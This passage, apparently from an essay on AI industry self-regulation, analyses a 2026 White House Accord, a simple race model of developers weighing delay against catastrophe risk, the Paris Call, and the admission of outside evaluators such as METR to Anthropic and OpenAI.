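Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them, "who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, had already reported in August that smaller labs were unhappy about a voluntary framework that came out of a White House meeting with the largest AI companies.

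Gomez has a commercial interest, since Cohere competes with those companies, but his worry has a sound basis. If a required set of tests cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1 percent of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion and 10 percent at one that earns $200 million. The founders could believe in the tests and still profit from the burden on smaller rivals.

Other critics doubt that an industry can police itself at all. Stan mentions Bill Gates, who said self-regulation is not enough for AI, and former Meta executive Nick Clegg. The founders can reply that they asked for federal oversight and didn't get it. A few companies can also agree on a first set of rules much faster than fifty could.

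The founders' need for money and Gomez's demand for a say have partly the same solution. A body that set fees by revenue and gave each member a vote would be harder to call a cartel, and it would leave fewer companies outside to free-ride. But having more members would also slow its decisions.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behavior, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all three. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set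 standards.

The Accord creates no legal requirements, no joint budget and no penalties. Trump called it morally binding. According to its text, laws may make sense later, but the signers committed without waiting for them, and no signer's promises depend on another's.

Every signer pays for its own controls, so a rival can't use up money that another has contributed. But one company's carelessness can harm everyone, as in the weakest-link problem of guarding a shared secret. If each of the six has an independent 10 percent chance of failing to maintain its controls, there is a 53 percent chance that all six maintain them. The outside auditors could catch some of these lapses, but the Accord doesn't require anyone to publish the results, and if they aren't published, a company would have to trust its rivals' audits without seeing them.

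Supporters and critics disagree mostly about what should come next. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks described the companies as "accepting responsibility", according to Basu. Londono (2026), at the libertarian Cato Institute, defends such voluntary commitments in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. He considers the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" from the White House and leading AI companies a positive step in many ways, but one that leaves questions unanswered.

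The case for the Accord is stronger if the companies would otherwise have agreed to nothing. It brought in Meta and xAI, which are not part of either research fund or the group planning the standards body. Its regular meetings also give six companies a chance to discuss a joint budget, although Gan notes that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

### Gan's calculation of what the Accord changes

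Gan uses his model of a race between three developers to assess the Accord, and concludes that it won't slow them down. The model covers a period that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the developers put 50 percent of their computing power into capability research and 5 percent into safety, and the period lasts 18 months.

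A developer that slows down loses some of its chance at a commercial prize, which makes up half of everything the developers have at stake. A catastrophe would cost all three their entire stake. Gan asks how much a month of delay must reduce the total danger before a developer accepts it. His answer is:

nd + k(n − 1)s

In this formula, n is the number of developers, d is the monthly rate at which they discount future gains, k measures how much a month's lead raises a developer's odds of winning, and s is the prize's share of the total stake. With Gan's numbers, the formula gives 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. If a common rule set the same pace for all three developers, none could gain a lead and the group would take all of the danger into account, so it would accept a month of delay even if that reduced the danger by only 0.25 percent.

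The Accord doesn't change any term in the formula, so the race continues at the same speed. Gan also calculates what would happen if audits led every developer to spend more on safety.

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Racing, 5% spent on safety | 50% | 75% |
| Racing, 10% spent on safety | 59% | 67.5% |
| Racing, 25% spent on safety | 75% | 53.6% |
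| One developer slows to the common rule's pace | 0.06% for that developer, 35% for the others | 57% |
| Common rule for all three, 5% spent on safety | 0.06% | 6% |

Under the common rule, the period would last 69 months instead of 18. In the model, the one other way to reach that pace is for every developer to publish its capability findings immediately, so that nobody can get ahead. The Accord requires neither the common rule nor immediate publication.

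These figures depend heavily on what Gan assumes. When he starts from a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent. He also chose the value of k that makes the developers race at 50 percent, so the model doesn't independently show that they would. Developers in the model earn nothing from customers during the race. In the row with 25 percent spent on safety, they use all their remaining computing power for research and none for customers. Real companies need revenue from customers, so they would probably not speed up as much.

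Gan's conclusion about speed also follows from his assumption that the Accord affects only safety work. An auditor who found a dangerous flaw, or a board committee that halted a training run, would slow a company down. He acknowledges that the model doesn't measure how well such oversight works.

### The Paris Call

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signers promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

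The alerts resemble the incident-reporting channel discussed earlier. If useful statistics require reports from four of the five companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI), the Paris Call can't supply them, because Google and Meta didn't sign. It could still spread individual warnings. It's hard to predict how much the signers will share, because each can decide for itself what counts as serious.

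### From an employees' appeal to outside evaluators

In July 2026, before the companies made these promises, many of their staff were among the 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. They argued that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and political means to slow down jointly.

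The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms", and that he would like companies to start designing them before the government gets involved. Common knowledge can reduce fear, because a company that wants to slow down learns that people at its rivals want the same. But the statement binds no company, and it resembles the yes-or-no messages that barely helped in experiments, since it doesn't specify what each company would do.

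Amodei's proposal in September was more specific. He published his essay on slowing down on the morning of September 12, and by that evening Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Hassabis had endorsed its direction (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Sacks responded by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

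In one of his proposals, Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to give outside evaluators the access of an employee, with offices, badges and company laptops. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News.

Both companies acted on it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had received such access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organizations. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

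This looks like leading by example. Anthropic moved first without knowing whether anyone would follow, and OpenAI kept its word within about two months. But both companies were under the same pressure. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning, and members of Congress wanted action before the midterm elections. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it didn't choose. Given that pressure, OpenAI might soon have admitted evaluators even if Anthropic hadn't moved first.

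The step was also cheap compared with the test facility. Suppose hosting evaluators costs a company $5 million a year and L is 1.2. To act alone, the company would need a private benefit of $11 million, which greater trust from customers might provide. For a $100 million payment, it would need $220 million. Admitting evaluators could cost more if they exposed a serious problem, and a company that continued to admit them after that would give stronger evidence of leadership. A decision by Google, Meta or xAI to offer the same access would also give stronger evidence.

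Even if Anthropic led by example, that approach may not work for a threshold fund. A large opening pledge to the test facility could lead rivals to pay less, because less money would remain to be raised. Anthropic's move gave OpenAI no such reason to do less, since work by Anthropic's evaluators doesn't replace work by OpenAI's.
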